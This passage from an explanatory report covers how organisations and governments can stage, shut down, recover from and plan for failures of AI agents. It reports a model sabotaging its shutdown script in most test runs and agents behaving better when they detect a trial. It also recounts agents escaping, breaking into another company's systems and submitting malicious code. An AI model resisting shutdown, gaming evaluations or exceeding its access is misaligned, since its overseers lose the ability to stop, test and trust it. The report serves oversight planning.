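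#### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, an organisation starts an agent with little work and little freedom, and gives it more of both as it proves reliable. Suppose the telephone company lets a new refund agent handle 100 claims a day for 30 days while a person checks every payment. A fault that affects one claim in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in those 3,000 claims. If it affects one claim in a million, the chance is 0.3%.

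A staged rollout is therefore good at finding common faults but not rare ones. It can also miss faults that appear only when thousands of agents work at once, and an agent that recognises a trial may behave better during it. The company would need to repeat the trial whenever its vendor updates the model, possibly every couple of months.

#### A shutdown that works

The control that stops an agent must be somewhere the agent cannot change it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which models could edit the script that was about to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. Telling the models more clearly that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage, but some models still sabotaged the script. An organisation can stop a model without its cooperation by cancelling the model's credentials or cutting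 power to the computer it runs on. OpenAI's halt system works at the level of the computers for a similar reason.

Switching off an AI agent may not stop everything it started. It may have launched other agents, scheduled tasks for later or left payments waiting at the bank. An organisation can find out reliably only by switching the agent off on an ordinary day, with staff ready to take over, and measuring how long it takes for the last action to stop.

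Such a drill would also show which other services fail. If the power company switches its agent off and nobody is operating the substations, the shutdown may cause the blackout it was supposed to prevent. The company therefore needs a way to shut the agent down partially. It could stop the agent from operating switches but keep using its forecasts, while an older automatic system or human operators take over the switching. This works only if the company has maintained the older system and tested it with the current network.

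### Repairing the damage

An organisation can restore its data from a backup if the backup predates the fault and the agent cannot alter or delete it. Suppose the refund agent begins corrupting customer records on 1 March and staff notice on 1 June. If the company keeps backups for 30 days, every copy contains errors. A copy from February would be clean, but restoring it would erase three months of genuine changes. To keep those changes, the company needs a log that separates the agent's changes from everyone else's. The six agencies recommend in their joint guidance that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete logs.

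A backup cannot recover money paid to strangers or make published information secret again. A delay can sometimes prevent such losses. When the faulty billing log led the refund agent to pay out $1.2 million in 90 seconds, the supervisor noticed after ten minutes. If the company had held every refund for a day, the supervisor could have cancelled them all, but honest customers would have waited a day longer for their money.

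While staff repair the system, somebody has to do its work. The telephone company receives 1,500 claims a day, and its three remaining clerks can process 150. It could decide in advance which claims matter most, such as those from customers who lost the most money. It could also train 27 employees from other departments to process claims by hand. One day of practice each per quarter would take 108 working days a year in total, or about half of one full-time job. If they worked at half a clerk's speed in an emergency, they and the three clerks would handle 825 claims a day, more than half. Training them would cost far less than keeping 30 clerks, but the other departments would lose 27 people while the emergency lasted.

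### What engineering hazard analysis adds

Barrett and colleagues apply System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to AI. This method looks for accidents that can happen even when no part is broken, which many traditional safety methods miss. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each process, which commands each controller can give and what information it gets back. Finally, they ask how each command could become unsafe and why that might happen.

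A command to stop an agent could be unsafe in several ways.

| How the command could fail | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The supervisor does not know that the refund agent is paying the wrong people |
| Giving it makes things worse | Knight's technicians removed new code from healthy servers and activated the old fault on them |
| It comes too late | The agent has already sent the payments |
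| It ends too soon | The agent restarts automatically before anyone has corrected the billing log |

An analysis of this kind might have helped Knight Capital by showing that the only information reaching the people who could stop the router was 97 emails that nobody was expected to read.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used STPA and two related methods to examine a generic AI company whose staff use a coding agent. It found that published safety frameworks described the authority to pause or restrict an agent but did not specify who held it. The frameworks specified who could temporarily expand an agent's use before an audit, but not who could reduce it again.

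Good safeguards might decay during normal work. Staff grant exceptions to the agent's permissions and forget to withdraw them. They delete alarm rules that have never caught anything, and the number of reviewers stays the same while the agent writes more code. Each decision is sensible, but together they weaken every safeguard. Reviewers also usually read the agent's explanation along with its code, so they may check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently.

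These are hypotheses about what could go wrong, because Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not observe a real company. Other analysts might have drawn a different map, and the methods do not show which problem is most likely. The method for studying gradual decay also assumes that nobody is deliberately evading the safeguards, so it would need changes to cover a scheming model. The analysis is useful in practice because it suggests what a company could measure, such as how many permission exceptions are still open, how old they are, and how long staff take to act on an alarm.

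### What governments have prepared

In 2025 Somani and colleagues found that governments had no common way to recognise a loss of control and that companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. Detection relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring. They recommended agreed criteria, regular training exercises, mandatory reporting and protected channels for employees who raise concerns. Some reporting laws have followed, but The Future Society, an advocacy group, points out that reporting an incident is different from responding to it. It says the United States has no federal plan for responding to a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

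According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. This makes officials responsible for monitoring AI incidents, but it doesn't show that anyone has rehearsed a response.

#### Exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise at RAND in which participants played senior American security officials. In the scenario, a massive cyberattack had hit the country, and at first nobody knew who was behind it. About a week later, the officials learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through computer networks around the world.

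Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and some of these responses were incompatible. Many doubted that the country could respond effectively once the agents had spread so widely. They wanted secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan to find compromised systems and shut them down. They thought the government had neither made such a plan nor built the means to carry it out, and noted that it would depend on private companies for information about the affected networks.

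The Institute for Security and Technology also ran two exercises, in April and June 2025, about a loss of control at an AI company. It concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI systems could do. Exercises like these are good at revealing missing plans but provide little evidence of how likely the emergency is, because the organisers choose the scenario, and RAND's began after the best opportunities to contain the agents had passed.

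#### Advice to organisations

Advice for individual organisations is much more detailed. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced the five countries' joint guidance on 1 May. The agencies tell organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Australian agency again urged care, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026).

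Many organisations in EY's survey already go further than this advice allows by letting their agents make or approve material business decisions. The advice is voluntary, so companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The previous year's edition focused on assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The new edition adds society's ability to withstand failures, because misuse and malfunctions have increased despite efforts to prevent them. Its ten principles for managing agents include narrow permissions, traceable identities and the ability to interrupt an agent. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) similarly thinks damaging AI incidents may become a persistent problem,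 and treats resilience as part of a country's competitiveness.

### Whether existing practice is enough

One could argue that organisations already have the methods they need for AI agents, because they have long dealt with faulty software, dishonest employees and power cuts, and that talk of a new kind of emergency distracts them from using those methods. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners support part of this view. They describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and advise organisations to manage AI security within their existing cybersecurity arrangements.

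Incidents so far also support this view. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent ones. Anthropic's agents reached outside systems because of a configuration error, and Amazon responded to the Kiro outage with ordinary peer review. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and a human maintainer rejected Mythos 5's malicious code. Governments may also be able to build on existing arrangements for wider emergencies. Chatham House, a British research institute, suggests extending the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, to cover financial shocks caused by AI.

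However, a defence that worked against older agents may fail against newer ones. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI said that the weakness its agents used to escape was not new, and that earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. The Australian agency and its partners also warn that rules written for human staff do not always suit agents, and that security tools and standards for agents are still immature. Ordinary continuity plans usually assume that a failed system stops working, but a misdirected agent may keep working and look normal in the logs.

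Liability gives companies a reason to close such gaps before anyone gets hurt, but *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes the effectiveness of legal measures in reducing catastrophic risks as uncertain. A company worth $50 million cannot pay for a $2 billion blackout, so the threat of a lawsuit does not make it account for the full damage. Liability also works slowly. The regulator penalised Knight Capital more than a year after its losses.
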